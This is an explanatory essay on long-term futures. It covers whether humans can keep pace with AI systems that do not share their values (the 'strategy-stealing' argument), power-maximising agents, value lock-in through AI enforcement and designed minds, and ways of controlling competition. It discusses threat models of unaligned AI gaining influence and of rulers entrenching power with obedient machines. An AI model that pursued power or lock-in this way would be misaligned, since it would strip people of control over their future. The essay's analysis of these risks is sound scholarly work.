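The general version of this reply is named after an argument about games. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as though she were playing second. An extra mark never hurts in this game, so she would always win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

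In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applied the idea to competition between humans and AI systems that do not share human values. Suppose that such systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups and each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI systems do, by symmetry humans should end up with 99 per cent of the influence. The assumption is that agents can turn a good plan for any long-term goal into a plan for gaining influence that they can decide how to use later. Christiano wanted to find out how this assumption might fail, and Wei Dai suggested that people may be unable to copy a strategy too complex for them to understand.

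The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed these failures in a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He distinguished labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values concern. When a parent hires a guard to watch over her sleeping children, the guard does the labour, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. But if they could direct machines that did compete, and spend the proceeds on human lives, their values might still be competitive.

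Carlsmith finds this picture strange and is not sure that a mind's goals separate so neatly from the rest of it. This doubt is especially important for posthumans descended from us. A probe might carry good aims as fixed instructions, but a person's character consists partly of habits, and someone who drives hard bargains for centuries may come to enjoy it. One commenter on the talk pointed out that "values" can mean either the strategies by which a creature or culture survives or goals unrelated to survival. Strategy-stealing protects goals much better than habits, so a posthuman could keep the aim of a kind world for a million years without treating anyone kindly during that time.

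### Losses that agreements can prevent

Some competition leaves every competitor worse off, as when two states both make their soldiers ruthless. Even unkind rivals have reason to agree to stop, but they need to be able to trust each other to keep the agreement. The same is true of space colonists who burn up galaxies in a race against each other. Even a civilisation that wanted to turn everything into paperclips, a stock example of a worthless goal, would rather have the galaxies than burn them. Carlsmith is optimistic that many such races can end in agreement, especially if technology makes promises more credible.

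No such bargain is possible with an agent that wants growth and power for their own sake. It might gladly burn a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner, and it would enjoy an arms race. Carlsmith at first called these values "locust-like", as Shulman had, but he regretted the term because it suggests vermin and proposed "power maximizer" instead. He treats power-maximising values as the hardest case for strategy-stealing, because a rival that wanted resources for anything else would have to be wasteful to keep up.

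He admits that this test is slightly unfair, since he can pick whichever opponent causes the most trouble, and actual competition may never produce it. But he also describes how such an opponent could emerge gradually. Money and territory are useful for almost any purpose, and someone who starts to want them for their own sake may gain a slight advantage over someone who wants them only as means. Power-maximising values could spread this way without anyone setting out to create them.

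### Other ways strategy-stealing can fail

An agent who refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than one who is willing to do all three. Honest people sometimes prosper anyway, because others want to deal with them. The disadvantage is greatest where nobody can detect a lie or the parties will never meet again.

An agent with no absolute rules can still find a winning strategy unacceptable because of the harm it does to people. If the most productive economy depended on its workers' misery, a group that wanted to reduce misery could not adopt that economy without causing misery itself. Millidge is more hopeful because he sees liberalism and democracy as social technologies that let people with different beliefs work together, and thinks competing AI systems might reinvent them. Carlsmith is less sure. He had already warned that we can learn little about the full range of possible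 political systems from about a hundred years of success for liberal societies.

People who want to protect frail biological humans have to provide them with air, food and shelter, and an enemy can threaten those humans. A rival with nobody to protect can put all its resources into growth and has no one an enemy could take hostage. Protectors who copied its strategy would have to leave their dependants, including children, unguarded.

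*Indifference to value drift.* A group that wants its successors to share its values has to check each new generation, work that a group indifferent to its successors' beliefs can skip.

Some values may be easier to spread than others. *Should we expect the future to be good* suggests that fanatical movements do well in frightening times because they offer simple ideas and a strong sense of belonging. Altruists could copy these movements' rallies and slogans, but if hatred of outsiders is what attracts recruits, they could not copy that without giving up their altruism.

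Agents who don't reflect on whether their strategy causes suffering can act sooner than those who do. Failing to reflect may be a mistake even by their own standards, but the agents who deliberate longest about space settlement will launch last. Estimates of how much is at stake vary widely. In one online exchange, a participant guessed that humanity would lose more than half of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate well. Another guessed that it would lose about 10 per cent through failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10 per cent through failures that are harder to avoid.

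Bad agents can have these handicaps too. Someone at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that they may also be unwilling to do certain things, and Carlsmith agreed that a rival with its own constraints or weak members to protect would lose that advantage. A dictator who cares only about his dynasty, for example, has vulnerable dependants and plenty of reason to fear value drift.

Markets may not reward good agents, even though a business that serves people well attracts customers. Carlsmith argues that markets respond to wishes in proportion to the money behind them. Two unconscious systems, one collecting staples and the other paperclips, could trade very efficiently and build excellent factories without benefiting anyone. A market would serve vulnerable people only as long as they, or someone who cared about them, could pay.

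### Whether defenders could hold what they have

Power-maximisers would be much less dangerous if they could not take territory from others. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that space favours the defender. He therefore estimated that ignoring power-maximisers would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The 20 per cent figure roughly follows if power-maximisers would take almost everything when attackers have the advantage and almost nothing when defenders do.

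Like Ćirković, he reasoned that distance would favour whoever already occupied a star system. He thought a small fraction of the system's resources would protect it unless an attacker spent far more. This is Assadi's defensive advantage at the scale of star systems, and it would keep even a slow-growing group safe from its bigger neighbours.

The same commenter gave a reason to doubt his own estimate. The most efficient structures in space might be enormous and unable to dodge, which would make them easy targets. Their owners would have to choose between efficient homes and safe ones. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that space favours defence, but he does not share their confidence.

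Defence would also be useless against an agent that could destroy everything and wanted to. Physicists have considered the possibility of vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that someone in our universe could trigger it. He left this out of his estimate because nobody would gain resources by doing so, but a very small group might be able to do unlimited harm.

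Defence also cannot protect galaxies that nobody has reached yet. The civilisation that sets out first and travels fastest gets the most of these, so the outcome depends on whether Shulman's Eudaimonians can match the Locusts' speed. The Eudaimonians would have no chance against aliens who had started millions of years earlier, but Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are close enough to worry about.

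### What a power-maximising world might contain

Even if power-maximisers took over, their world might have some value. Carlsmith objects to picturing it as mindless grey slime, because power-maximisers would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and competition would probably keep them learning. Someone in his audience suggested that a clever agent might release a simple self-replicating blight in each galaxy. Carlsmith agreed this was possible but thought such a blight would struggle against intelligent opponents.

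Carlsmith then asks which good things might come with power. Consciousness is a reasonable candidate if any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, but nobody knows whether that is true. He is less confident about pleasure. Some people hope that beauty comes with efficiency, as it seems to in a gazelle, but missiles are efficient too and he does not find them very beautiful. Like Tomasik, he has more hope for cooperation between useful allies than for kindness to the weak.

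A world of power-maximising agents would still have wars, but it might at least be varied, as Millidge also expects of competing AI systems. Carlsmith compares it to nature, which some people love and others find horrifying. He thinks such a future might be acceptable but could well be dreadful, and that the risk is too great to allow unlimited competition. Limiting competition also brings serious dangers, including tyranny.

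### Whether competition will stop shaping values

The strategy-stealing argument depends on what its critics call the decoupling of values from competition. Today, agents with some values do better than agents with others. Decoupling would happen if every capable agent competed in the same way and disagreed only about what to do with the proceeds. A single all-powerful AI system could bring this about, as could a large population of minds that knew how to build successors with exactly their own values. In either case, whatever values existed at that moment would shape the future.

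The main doubt is that making a more capable mind that shares one's values might be difficult, and agents that don't mind what their successors value could skip the work. Suppose two groups start at the same size. The careful group grows 1.9 times in each generation because it spends time checking its successors' values. The careless group doubles, but a tenth of its members abandon its values each time. The members who keep the careless group's original values multiply only 1.8 times per generation, so being careful preserves values better. But the careless group as a whole grows faster, and after 45 generations it is ten times the size of the careful one.

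One essayist who makes this argument gives continued competition a probability of at least 30 per cent. He points out that countries have sometimes had enormous influence through colonies that broke away, and that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to keep their members' beliefs from changing. He expects carelessness about successors to be most advantageous at a frontier, where many resources are unclaimed and the quickest take most of them. But a group that didn't care at all what its successors were like would not really be reproducing itself, so he expects selection to favour moderate care over none.

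A critic replied that a civilisation able to take stars apart would soon need only a tiny share of its resources to test a successor's values. A hostile successor would be a catastrophe, so even a paperclip-maker would check many times over. Since each mind would build a much more intelligent one, values might stop changing after only a handful of generations. The essayist answered that nobody knows how hard it will be to predict the behavior of an entirely new kind of mind. If agents do not solve this problem early, selection could act on them for a period that would feel very long to such fast minds.

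The critic's argument is strong for minds that have already mastered the design of other minds, but it applies less to the period before they do. The first posthumans would be no better at predicting their successors than their makers were at predicting them, and they might be under pressure to hurry. The values that eventually became stable could then be those of the group that took the most risks.

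Continued competition would make good values harder to pass on exactly, but it would also make it harder for a worthless goal to dominate forever, since a mind obsessed with paperclips would have the same trouble keeping its successors loyal. The essayist guesses that a future controlled by evolving AI systems, which he compares to an alien species, would be about a tenth as good as one controlled by humans. He thinks people could improve on that by building successors whose lives would be worth living on their own terms, such as uploads of a broad range of humans. Competition would alter their values, but not necessarily beyond recognition, since humans still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite the competition since then.

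## How posthuman values could become permanent

Competition would keep reshaping posthuman values, but it might end or reach a point where it no longer changed anything. The values the most powerful beings held at that point could last as long as civilisation. Earlier creeds and regimes faded largely because their supporters died and the next generation disagreed with them. Posthumans might not die, and they might be able to decide exactly what the next generation believes.

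### What counts as lock-in

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill points out that change remains possible in some of the most important cases of "lock-in", despite what the term suggests. A dictator who could give up power at any time over a million years, but never does, has still locked in his rule. Lock-in also doesn't require everything to stay the same, since a society could swing between boom and bust forever.

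MacAskill prefers a definition based on uncertainty, from *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if, before then, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

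Suppose that ten value systems each have a 10 per cent chance of ending up in charge. A war then leaves two of them with a 49 per cent chance each, while the other eight share the remaining 2 per cent. On this definition, the war came close to locking in values even though nobody yet knows which of the two will prevail. No exact point marks when the set of likely winners is small enough to count as lock-in, so MacAskill treats lock-in as an extreme form of "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily have gone another way, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably makes the future better or worse. He also allows values to include a method for revising them, so a society could lock in a commitment to open debate and go on changing most of its opinions.

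Some writers set a lower bar for permanence. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of a group called Formation Research, counts any feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or longer. Official Confucianism in China would qualify, since it lasted about two thousand years, with interruptions, before losing its hold in the early twentieth century. But this was very slow change rather than permanence, because nothing about the Han dynasty made it unlikely that China's rulers would ever adopt other values.

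Extinction also closes off possibilities, but it leaves none of us to hold any values. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe at around half. If both chances are one half, another civilisation would replace us in three cases out of four. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future therefore needs a reason to think our descendants would do better than these replacements, which depends partly on the values each would hold.

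### What could make values last

So far, death has limited how long any ruler could stay in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a machine to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies, so no successor would ever denounce him. The example is weaker than it looks, because each copy would want to be in charge, as Stalin did. Copies of a mind that cared about a cause rather than its own position would be much more dependable.

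Copies also have to stay accurate. Assadi notes that people now pass their values on mainly in writing, which loses information from the start and can itself be lost. Digital records can be repaired automatically. Suppose each copy of a value has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted in a given year. If its owners keep three copies and restore any that differs from the other two, the record fails only when at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, a chance of about three in a million. With seven copies, the chance is roughly 35 in a trillion. These numbers assume the copies fail independently, so someone who could tamper with all of them at once would defeat the scheme.

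An accurate record is useless unless someone keeps acting on it, and minds change as they learn. MacAskill describes how rulers might deal with this by writing a constitution, building an AI system to enforce it, and storing copies of the original system in several places. Whenever they doubted that later versions still followed the constitution, they could reload the original and ask it. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The original system would still follow the text, but it might be unable to apply it to situations its makers hadn't foreseen, such as a marriage between two minds that had since merged with a third.

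Rulers could also design their subjects to love them, and would then hardly need secret police. MacAskill thinks this is much more likely than the future dictatorship people tend to imagine, in which the population secretly hates the regime. Design could make values permanent even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and moral progress may work the same way. If ordinary, well-meaning parents could make sure their children shared their moral views, each generation would lose its chance to find out what its parents had got wrong.

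Finally, people could alter their own convictions. A zealot might choose to become certain of his religion regardless of the evidence. Someone else might change her beliefs to prove her loyalty to a party, or because her neighbours expected it. Some of these changes would make people less likely to reverse them. For example, a person who gave himself the wish to obey a certain teacher, and the wish to keep that wish, would be unlikely to undo either.

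A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post that presents the same argument, objected that self-modification and the design of new beings would make values less stable. That is true of a population that keeps experimenting, but if some of the available changes are irreversible, people who keep trying new ones will eventually make a change they can't undo. If 1 per cent of those still open to change fixed their values for good each year, 63 per cent of people would have done so after a century, and more than 99 per cent after five centuries. This could happen without anyone planning it, and they might all have fixed different values.

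Values can last only if nobody overthrows the people who hold them. Invaders, rebels, natural disasters and new inventions have upset most regimes. MacAskill expects advanced technology to remove many of these dangers, because better forecasting would prevent mistakes and obedient machines could put down revolts. Inventions would stop causing upheaval once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything useful. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves wildly for a while but still comes to rest, so past turbulence doesn't prove that turbulence will continue. The comparison holds only if technology does eventually stop producing surprises.

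### A winner that fixes its own values

Rivalry could make the victor's values permanent. Suppose two states have spent decades enhancing their soldiers out of fear of each other, and one conquers the other and then the rest of the world. Its leader expects revenge, so he spends his first ten years in power building a surveillance system that will probably keep him in power for another twenty. During those twenty years, his scientists stop him from ageing and learn to test his officials' loyalty, which secures his rule for the next forty. In that time, he has a new generation designed to admire him.

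MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" for the process in which a leader uses each period in power to secure a longer one, and so never needs a plan for ruling forever. Whether this works depends heavily on the leader's chance of keeping power through each period. If the periods start at ten years and keep doubling, 17 of them add up to more than a million years. A leader with a 99 per cent chance of getting through each period has an 84 per cent chance of lasting that long. With a 95 per cent chance per period, this falls to 42 per cent, and with a 90 per cent chance, to 17 per cent. To last, a regime would therefore have to improve its odds of surviving each period as well as lengthen the periods.

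MacAskill thinks the process of making values permanent may already have begun. If the United States won a race to build superintelligent machines and used them to enforce institutions based on its constitution, its eighteenth-century founders would have shaped the far future. Assadi quotes one of them, John Adams, who expected American institutions to last for thousands of years and warned that if they began badly, people would "never be able to return, unless it be by accident, to the right path".

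If a person or group seized global power, their character would matter a great deal. MacAskill expects such people to be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Even a milder dictator could avoid ever hearing an argument against his views. Decent rulers might also want to make their values permanent, because leaving the future open means accepting some risk that fascists will one day control it, so a government could easily see entrenching itself as a duty.

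Past rulers have tried to make their values permanent, with mixed success. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, Pope Innocent III's campaign against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. The policy reversed because Mary died and Elizabeth disagreed with her. If Mary had not aged, or could have designed her heir, she might have kept England Catholic for as long as she could defend the throne.

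### A contest that nobody can leave

Competition could also make a way of life permanent without anyone winning. Imagine ten communities of uploads that share a fixed supply of sunlight in proportion to the hours each spends gathering it. Each works ten hours a day and gets a tenth of the light, which is just enough to keep its members running. All would prefer to work eight hours.

If all ten communities cut their working day from ten hours to eight, each would still get a tenth. But a community that did so alone would get 8 parts in 98, or about 8.2 per cent, and would have to switch off nearly a fifth of its members. If they all agreed to the cut and one cheated by still working ten hours, it would get 10 parts in 82, or about 12.2 per cent, leaving less for the others. Without some way of enforcing an agreement, they all go on working ten hours.

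The industrial revolution transformed farming societies by changing what was profitable. If technology stopped advancing, as Assadi imagines, nothing similar might happen again, and the uploads could keep working ten-hour days until the sun died. They would be stuck because of what the others would do, so a reliable treaty, a world government or a good enough defence could still free them.

Competition may also never stabilize. Carlsmith notes that one competitor can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. A shark defeats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If strategies are related in this way, each one's success creates an opening for another, and the cycle can continue indefinitely, even after invention has ended.

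The contest over sunlight has locked in a working day but not any values. The uploads still want their two hours back, and would take them if someone offered to enforce an agreement. The outcome is much harder to undo if competition also changes what they want.

### When competition has already changed the choosers

Assadi warns that the chance to choose may come too late. Suppose that the uploads finally gain a way to enforce an eight-hour day and hold a vote. At the start of the contest, 90 per cent of them wanted shorter hours and 10 per cent were happy to work. In every generation, those happy to work leave 10 per cent more copies than the rest, and all copies inherit their originals' preference.

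| Generation in which they vote | Want an eight-hour day | Prefer to keep working |
|---|---:|---:|
| At the start | 90% | 10% |
| 10th | 78% | 22% |
| 20th | 57% | 43% |
| 30th | 34% | 66% |

A shorter working day wins the vote in the twentieth generation but loses in the thirtieth, and that vote could be free and fair. A constitution written after the thirtieth generation would protect the long working day. Error correction that might have preserved the founders' wishes would instead preserve the wishes of the minds that outbred them.

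The numbers don't measure whether the survivors are content. Assadi lists several changes that might make digital minds better at their jobs, including more joy in the work and more fear of doing it badly. Either could produce the ten-hour day. People who loved their work might have lost little, but people who worked out of dread would be miserable and might vote to continue because stopping frightened them.

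Late choosers might also find it harder to reach any agreement. Assadi discusses the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity should make conflict less attractive. A rich neighbour is a more tempting target, but rich people gain less from each extra dollar, and Garfinkel thinks the second effect is stronger. Assadi replies that this depends on how quickly people become satisfied, a feature of present human psychology that may not last. Selection might well favour minds that never felt they had enough, and great wealth would give them no reason to stop fighting.

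People who care about kindness today can act on it wherever it came from, and they have good reason to do so before others replace them. Competition shaped our ancestors too, and the uploads who wanted an eight-hour day got their taste for leisure from creatures that had survived earlier contests. No generation has been free of this influence, so we can't treat any generation's wishes as humanity's real ones. Someone might therefore object that the starting point is arbitrary, which is a fair objection to anyone who thinks present values are sacred.

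### The dilemma of control

Anyone who wants to protect good values from competition therefore has reason to end it early. But that requires an authority strong enough to restrain everyone, and whoever runs it may make their own values permanent instead. Waiting avoids this danger but gives competition more time to select against good values.

Bostrom proposes a singleton that would use taxes and subsidies to change which kinds of minds succeed. He says it could be fairly minimal, letting people experiment and intervening only against developments that threatened its constitution. No police force could reach distant colonies in time, so he suggests building into every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law requiring them to give any offspring the same desire. He also wants the checks on each new generation to improve along with technology.

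For lasting loyalty, constant improvement in reliability matters more than very high reliability. If each generation of colonists had a 1 per cent chance of defecting, a line of them would have a 37 per cent chance of staying loyal for 100 generations and less than a 1 per cent chance for 500. If the chance of defecting started at 1 per cent and halved with each generation, the line would have about a 98 per cent chance of staying loyal forever. But a singleton that could keep its colonists loyal to decent laws this way could also keep them loyal to cruel ones.

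Carlsmith finds this approach frightening, though he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of it, at least against power-maximisers. The restrictions he has in mind include bans on creating certain kinds of minds, and limits on reproduction, space settlement, technical progress and armies. He compares them to the actions of Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also doubts that the control could ever be complete, because selection happens at many levels at once. A government that stopped firms and countries from competing might still promote whichever of its officials were best at getting promoted.

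People who favour central control usually picture the version they would design themselves, and Carlsmith warns that they may get a different one. He fears totalitarian rule, but also a world government that becomes incompetent and keeps newcomers out, as a guild or monopoly can. Growth and discovery might stop. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that a worldwide tyranny could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation would help it survive. Its leaders could refuse all change, which is much easier than working out which changes threaten them. Their subjects would see no foreign country where life was better.

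Assadi also doubts that deliberate action would achieve much. He measures how tractable a problem is by how far a serious effort would reduce its probability:

Tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given an effort to prevent it)

In a hypothetical case where an effort lowered the chance of value erosion from 15 to 14 per cent, the problem's tractability would be one percentage point. If the effort also raised the chance of a permanent world tyranny by two points, it would do more harm than good if the tyranny were more than half as bad as the erosion. Assadi expects the gain to be small for a more general reason. The people most worried about value erosion tend to believe that competition shapes history more than leaders' decisions do. If they are right, they should doubt their own power to change the course of history through deliberate decisions.

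This reasoning does not show that the effort is hopeless. Even if decisions have little effect while rivals are evenly matched, they may matter a great deal at rare moments, such as the founding of a world government or the first settlement of other stars.

Hanson objects to the aim as well as the means, since he accepts that his descendants' values will differ from his. According to Assadi, he also worries that firms, legal systems and software all seem to "rot" with age, as living bodies do, and that a world government might too. Competitors normally replace old firms before they get too bad, but a world government would have no competitor to take over.

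Hanson's objection is easy to sympathise with, since Roman senators with the power to fix their descendants' values would presumably have made slavery permanent. But it is weaker against rules that leave nearly everything open. A rule against breeding minds that are driven to work by terror would constrain our descendants in one respect, but it would protect many of them from a far worse constraint imposed by whoever made them.

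### Possible middle courses

Several proposals are meant to avoid both unlimited competition and a permanent settlement. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill supports this "long reflection" in *What We Owe the Future*. Under this proposal, the uploads in the earlier example would hold their vote in the first generation, after a debate that might last centuries.

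Someone would have to keep the peace throughout the reflection and then give up the role, and no institution's record justifies much confidence that it would do both. The proposal also assumes that people would neither lock in their beliefs before the reflection ended nor drift under social pressure. Nobody could be allowed to leave early, because the people who had reflected least would then reach other stars first. Even a peaceful reflection might not end in agreement, so people would probably still need to bargain afterwards.

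A less ambitious plan is to take only reversible steps. The contents of Forethought's *Better Futures*, an essay collection that includes MacAskill's, list "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. Britain has used such commitments for centuries. Parliament has to renew the law that governs the armed forces every few years, so that no government can keep a standing army without Parliament's consent. In practice Parliament always renews it, which shows how easily a temporary power becomes lasting even when nobody abuses it.

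Bostrom suggests that individuals could also take precautions through "safety pacts", in which a person who plans to alter her own mind authorizes people she trusts to reverse the change if she would not have approved of the result beforehand. An upload could appoint an unaltered copy of herself, which could undo a change that made her crueller even if the new version protested. This assumes that the guardian stays unaltered and keeps the power to act, which would be difficult if the altered person had become much cleverer than the guardian.

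Some steps can't be reversed. MacAskill estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast probes to every star in the galaxy and to all the other galaxies within reach. Nobody could call the probes back after launch, so a cautious civilisation would have to delay sending them, and this would work only if everyone else delayed too.

*Dividing power* among several groups would keep any one of them from permanently setting everyone's values. Assadi thinks agreements between states may be a more promising goal than a world government. He suggests that peace treaties could work like the climate treaties proposed by Jon Hovi and colleagues, in which countries deposit large sums of money in advance and forfeit them if they cheat. Someone every party trusts would have to hold the deposit, and it would have to be worth more than the gains from cheating, so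 it would not deter a state that expected to conquer the world by cheating.

Dividing power among groups would be more secure if defenders had a large and lasting advantage, as they might between stars, because the groups would not need to trust one another. But their borders would also be permanent, so MacAskill stresses that the first allocation would matter for as long as civilisation lasted. The fastest groups would own nearly everything if groups could keep whatever star systems they reached first, and the richest would if governments auctioned them. Strong defences would also protect every tyrant from outside interference. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk observed that if a distant branch of humanity began to cause terrible suffering, its neighbours could not win even a just war to stop it. Divided power would prevent a single mistake from spreading everywhere, but people would have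 to tolerate nearby mistakes they could not correct.

The narrowest proposal is to ban only the most dangerous values and leave the rest to competition. Someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested that people could agree to allow every kind of mind except power-maximisers. Carlsmith thought this would help if the range of dangerous values really were narrow, though sadists might also need to be banned.

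A narrow ban on certain values would work only if inspectors could recognise them. Obvious fanatics would be easy to exclude, but power-maximising values can develop gradually. Inspectors would have to choose a cut-off, and ambitious minds would cluster just below it. They would also have to monitor every laboratory and colony, since a single lapse might let a fast-growing population escape. An authority with enough access to enforce the ban could add to the list of forbidden values whenever it liked.

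MacAskill acknowledges a paradox in all such plans, which is that keeping values open may require locking in some institutions, such as free speech or a ban on seizing other people's territory. Constitutions already do this on a small scale. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, because its drafters had seen an elected parliament vote its powers away. Such a clause binds later generations, but mainly by preventing them from binding the generations after them. It works as long as enough people in each generation want to enforce it, and posthuman technology might let someone make that desire permanent or eliminate it for good.
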